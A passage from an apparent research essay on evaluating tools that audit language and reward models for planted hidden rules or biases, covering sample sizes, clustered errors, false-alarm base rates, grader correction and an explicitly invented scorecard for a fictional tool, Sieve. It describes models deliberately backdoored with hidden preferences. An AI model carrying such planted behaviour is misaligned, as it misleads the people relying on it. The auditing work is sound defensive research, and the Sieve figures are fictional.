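Testers should report how many models failed the manipulation check and confirm that they excluded those models before running any tool. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their 56 language models on 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, and each showed that behaviour more strongly than the original model did. They also checked three retrained models for damage, and these kept 95.4% of the original's ability to follow instructions.

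A scorecard should report the investigator's budget in a precise unit. *AuditBench* did not count tool outputs toward the investigator's token limit, and one call to a scaffolded tool could return 100 responses, so some of the advantage of those tools may come from showing the investigator more of the model's behaviour. For a reward model, a natural unit is the number of responses the investigator can submit for scoring.

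Averages can hide cases where a tool is useless. Scaffolded text completion had the best average in the original *AuditBench* comparison. But on the hardest group of models, planted with conversations and trained with KTO, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The last item should cover everyone who planted rules, ran the tool or graded the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that a human audit can't be repeated with the same people once they know the answer. Automated investigators can start fresh each time, but their developers may know the rules and adjust the tool to suit those rules.

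### How many planted models a test needs

Suppose a tool names the planted rule in eight of ten models. The usual normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.8 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10), or 55% to 105%, and no tool can find more than all the rules. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval works better in small samples:

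[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of models and z is 1.96. For eight out of ten, this is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 49% to 94%. The tool might find half of all such rules or nearly all of them.

A perfect record on clean models is also weaker evidence than it looks. A tool that raises false alarms on 14% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on a sample of 20, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Ruling out a rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 clean models with no false alarms.

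Comparing two tools takes far more models. The number that each tool needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level. With rates of 75% and 80%, this is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 independent trials per tool. Running both tools on the same models can reduce the number. If one tool alone succeeds on 10% of models and the other alone on 5%, about 470 shared models are enough. To tell 50% from 80%, about 36 models per tool will do. A benchmark with a few dozen planted models can therefore separate a good tool from a poor one, but it can't rank several good ones.

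### Why repeated runs are not independent

Running each tool many times on a few models could bring the total to 1,100 trials, but it would reveal very little about how the tool would do on other rules. All the runs on one planted model share its rule, its bonus and its weights, so most will succeed if the rule is easy to find and most will fail if it is hard. The extra runs measure how much luck affects the investigator.

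*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for results that come in groups:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here n is the number of runs, s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, s̄ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different runs on the same model. Suppose a tool has ten runs on each of ten models and succeeds every time on eight models and never on the other two. The success rate is 80 out of 100, and the ordinary standard error is 4 points. The sum is 144, so the clustered standard error is √(0.0016 + 0.0144), or 12.6 points. One run on each model would give the same standard error, so the other 90 runs added no precision. The Wilson interval also assumes independent trials, so its input here should be eight successes out of ten, not 80 out of 100.

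In *AuditBench*, each tool had 896 runs, but these covered only 14 behaviours. The standard error for scaffolded text completion's 58.0% success rate would be 1.6 points if all the runs were independent, and about 13 points if every run on a behaviour had the same result. Real results usually fall between these extremes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, notes that accounting for repeated sampling can more than triple the standard error. Testers should therefore group runs by rule when several models have the same rule.

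### When most models are clean

If biased reward models are rarer in practice than in a test, a larger share of a tool's alarms will be false in practice. Suppose a tool detects 80% of biased models and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, 80 of every 90 alarms (89%) are correct.

Now suppose only one model in 20 has the kind of bias the tool looks for. Of 1,000 models, 50 are biased, and the tool flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models are biased, or about 30%.

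The false alarm rate matters most here. Cutting it from 10% to 1% would make 81% of the alarms correct. But a test on 20 clean models is too small to distinguish these rates. Even if it produces no false alarms, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 14%, and the share of correct alarms anywhere from 100% down to 23%. A scorecard should therefore report recall and the false alarm rate separately, so that readers can apply their own estimate of how common biased models are.

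### Grading answers in free text

Most investigators write their answers in words, so testers need a grading scheme before they see any answers. For the list model, the grades might be:

| Answer | Feature | Exact form |
|---|---|---|
| "Longer responses" | None | None |
| "Structured formatting" | Partial | None |
| "Bulleted lists" | Full | None |
| "A bonus for any bulleted list, on every prompt" | Full | Partial, because the size is missing |
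| "A fixed bonus of 1 point for any bulleted list, on every prompt" | Full | Full |

Partial credit preserves information that a pass mark would lose, but averaging the scores discards some of it. A tool that is half right about every model and a tool that is completely right about half of them and wrong about the rest both average 0.5. A scorecard should therefore give the number of answers at each grade. It should also limit the number of guesses, since a tool could otherwise earn full credit by listing many possible rules.

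Language models now do much of this grading, and their mistakes bias the results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction based on two figures. Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Then

corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

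A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% will accept 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54% of the answers from a tool that is right about 40% of models, and 78% of the answers from a tool that is right about 80%. The better tool's lead shrinks from 40 points to 24, and the weaker tool looks much better than it is. The formula turns 54% back into 40% and 78% back into 80%.

People have to grade a sample of answers by hand to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and the size of this sample limits how precise the corrected figure can be. With 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, the corrected figure of 40% has a margin of at least about 10 points either way, however many audits the testers run. With 100 audits, the margin is about 19 points.

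Many investigators also submit several guesses. If a grader judges them separately and wrongly accepts 3% of wrong guesses, ten wrong guesses have a 26% chance of counting as a success. Testers can easily check for this error by asking the grader to compare each answer with the rule from a different model. The grader should reject nearly all of these answers, but they are easier to reject than near misses, so the hand-graded sample still needs plenty of near misses like "structured formatting".

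A grader may also be more lenient with one tool than with another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one estimate of the grader's errors for everything it grades can then reverse a ranking. Suppose tool A is right about 60% of models and writes precise answers, which the grader judges with 90% sensitivity and specificity. Tool B is right about 50% but writes vague answers, which the grader judges with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The grader would mark 58% of A's answers and 62.5% of B's as correct, and adjusting both figures with the same error estimate would leave B ahead.

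| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 50% |
| Raw rate from the grader | 58% | 62.5% |
| Corrected with the grader's errors on A | 60% | 65.6% |
| Corrected with the grader's errors on each tool | 60% | 50% |

Using one estimate of the grader's accuracy for every system makes the error slightly worse than no correction at all. Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, for each system whose answers the grader judges. A J of 1 means perfect grading, and 0 means the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often. In a test on biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.53 for one language model's answers and only 0.18 for another's. Hiding the tool's name from the grader is sensible, but it won't prevent such differences in accuracy if the tools write in different styles.

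### False discoveries among many features

A white-box tool can produce thousands of candidate features. If a researcher tests 512 irrelevant features for a link with the reward at the 5% level, about 26 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction that Wang and colleagues use makes even one false positive unlikely, but with this many features it also misses many real ones. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported features that are false.

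Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs. A knockoff is a random copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. A single regression then predicts the outcome from all the features and all their knockoffs. Each feature gets a score,

W = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its knockoff|.

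If a feature is irrelevant, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have W at or above t. For a target rate of 10%, the procedure picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this to a language model with 70 million parameters, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The study kept the 512 most active of 32,768 autoencoder features, and the procedure selected 129 of them. Meeting the 10% target implies that at most 11 features had equally large negative scores.

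The paper suggests reporting that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false. This is too strong, because the guarantee concerns the average over many repetitions, and any one list could be worse. The paper also treats the other 383 features as noise, though some may have had effects too weak to detect. The knockoffs are drawn from normal distributions, while autoencoder features are often exactly zero, so the guarantee may not hold in practice. Shuffling the labels would test this, because no feature would then be relevant and the procedure should select one or more features in at most about 10% of shuffles.

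Knockoffs are poorly suited to planted rules. Because of the 1 in the formula, the procedure can't meet a 10% target unless it selects at least ten features, so if the list bonus depends on only three, it must either report nothing or include at least seven others. Knockoffs are more useful for checking a long list of features from an ordinary reward model, with the reward as the outcome. Even then, they test only whether a feature helps predict the reward, so researchers would still need to change the feature and measure the effect.

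### Scoring explanations by the decisions they improve

Correct explanations are not always useful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a review of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. The paper proposes scoring an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. This requires a list of possible actions, the unknown facts that matter, the probability of each fact, and a payoff for every combination of actions and facts.

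Suppose a developer must either release a reward model or retrain it. Retraining costs 1 unit and removes any bias, while releasing a biased model costs 10. One model in 20 is biased. Without a tool, the best policy is to release every model, at an average cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. With the tool from the earlier example, the developer retrains the 13.5% of models that it flags, at an average cost of 0.135. Releasing the 1% of models that are biased but not flagged adds 0.1. The total is 0.235, so the tool saves 0.265 per model.

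If releasing a biased model costs only 2, the same tool is worth nothing. A flagged model has a 30% chance of being biased, so releasing it costs 0.6 on average. That is less than the cost of retraining, so the developer should ignore the alarm. In this example, an alarm is worth acting on only if releasing a biased model costs at least 3.4 times as much as retraining.

Guo and colleagues separate the value of an explanation into three quantities. The theoretical value is what an ideal decision-maker could gain from all the available information. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people don't achieve on their own, and the behavioural value is the measured effect of giving them the explanation. In an example about whether to perform a biopsy, the theoretical value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the payoff without any information about the patient. If it had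 been close to zero, no explanation could have helped much.

An explanation computed only from a model's input and output provably can't help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. Such explanations are useful only because real people can't extract everything from the data. A white-box tool's output also depends on the model's weights, so it can give even an ideal black-box auditor new information, up to the limit that *Pando* derives.

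This approach suits a developer who knows which decision they face and can roughly estimate the costs. It is harder to use in a published benchmark, whose readers face different decisions. Testers could report the savings for several cost ratios, as long as they also report the recall and false alarm rate used to calculate them.

### A scorecard for an invented tool

Sieve is an invented white-box tool for reward models, and all its results are invented too. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

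| Item | Sieve (invented) |
|---|---|
| Planted rules | 40 models, each with a different rule and a 1-point bonus; ten rules each about phrases, formatting, tone, and formatting on how-to questions only |
| Planting method | Relabelled preference data for 20 models, fine-tuning on scores for 20 |
| Manipulation check | Testers trained 46 models and excluded six that failed on 200 counterfactual pairs |
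| Access and budget | Weights, activations and 500 scored responses per model; one guess |
| Presence | 34 of 40 (71% to 93%) |
| Feature | 26 of 40 (50% to 78%) |
| Exact form | 10 of 40 (14% to 40%) |
| Prediction | Right winner in 70% of new pairs on which the planted and clean models disagree |
| Black-box investigator with 500 scored responses | Feature: 22 of 40; prediction: 68% |
| False alarms | 3 of 20 clean models (5% to 36%) |
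| Feature, by planting method | Relabelled data: 9 of 20 (black-box: 11); fine-tuning: 17 of 20 (black-box: 11) |
| Feature, by rule type | Phrases 10 of 10, formatting 8, tone 5, how-to questions 3 |
| Worst case | 0 of 5, for how-to rules planted with relabelled data |
| Unplanted models | 7 of 12 reported preferences changed the score as predicted |
| Grader | Accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones |
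| Who knew the answer | Sieve's developers planted the rules; investigators did not know them |

Sieve detects 85% of planted rules, the figure its developers would probably advertise, but it named the feature in only 65% of models and the exact rule in 25%. Correcting for the grader's errors barely changes the 65%. If one model in 20 were biased, a false alarm rate of 15% would mean that only 23% of Sieve's alarms were correct.

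The comparison with the black-box investigator is more worrying. Sieve named four more features, since it alone succeeded on seven models and the black-box investigator alone succeeded on three. Ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 34% of the time. The two tools' prediction scores are almost the same.

All of Sieve's lead over the black-box investigator comes from the fine-tuned models, where it found every rule the investigator found and six more. On models trained with relabelled data, which are closer to ordinary reward models, Sieve did slightly worse than the investigator. Sieve may be detecting traces of fine-tuning, so the reviewer would ask for a control with models fine-tuned on unrelated data.

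The worst-case score needs some caution because it is the lowest of eight small groups. If Sieve had a 65% chance of success on every model, at least one of the eight groups of five models would still have no successes about 4% of the time. The low score for how-to rules overall makes a real weakness more likely. The reviewer would also want someone other than the developers to plant the next set of rules, because the developers may have tuned Sieve to rules like these. Until then, the scorecard gives little reason to prefer Sieve to using the same 500 scores on counterfactual pairs.

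### Should there be one overall score?

A single score would make tools easier to rank, and people choosing a tool need some way to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. It would also stop developers from promoting only their best result on the scorecard. A formula fixed before the test would at least treat every tool alike.

Choosing a formula for a combined score is difficult because the weights can change which tool ranks first. Suppose one tool has 90% recall and correctly clears 60% of clean models, while another has 70% recall and clears 95%. With equal weights, the second tool scores higher, 82.5 to 75. If recall counts for 80% of the score, the first scores higher, 84 to 75. Neither weighting is right for every user, because the harm from missed biases and false alarms differs between users.

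Results from He and colleagues show how an average can hide a weakness. A language model rated each explanation from 0 to 2 on how well it distinguished the two responses, whether its scope was right, and whether it had the direction of the preference right. For one reward model, contrastive explanations averaged 0.69, 1.06 and 0.49 on these qualities. Their "Overall" score of 0.75 doesn't show how often the direction was wrong. The best version of RewardExplainer scored 1.65 on the same scale, although fewer than half of its claims passed both edits. He and colleagues report all the components beside the average, so readers can see both problems.

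The case against a general score is stronger. In an average, good results on easy rules can offset a high false alarm rate, and once developers compete on the score, they have a reason to improve whatever is easiest to improve. Someone who needs one number for a particular decision can calculate the expected saving from the scorecard's results, their own costs and their estimate of how many models are biased.
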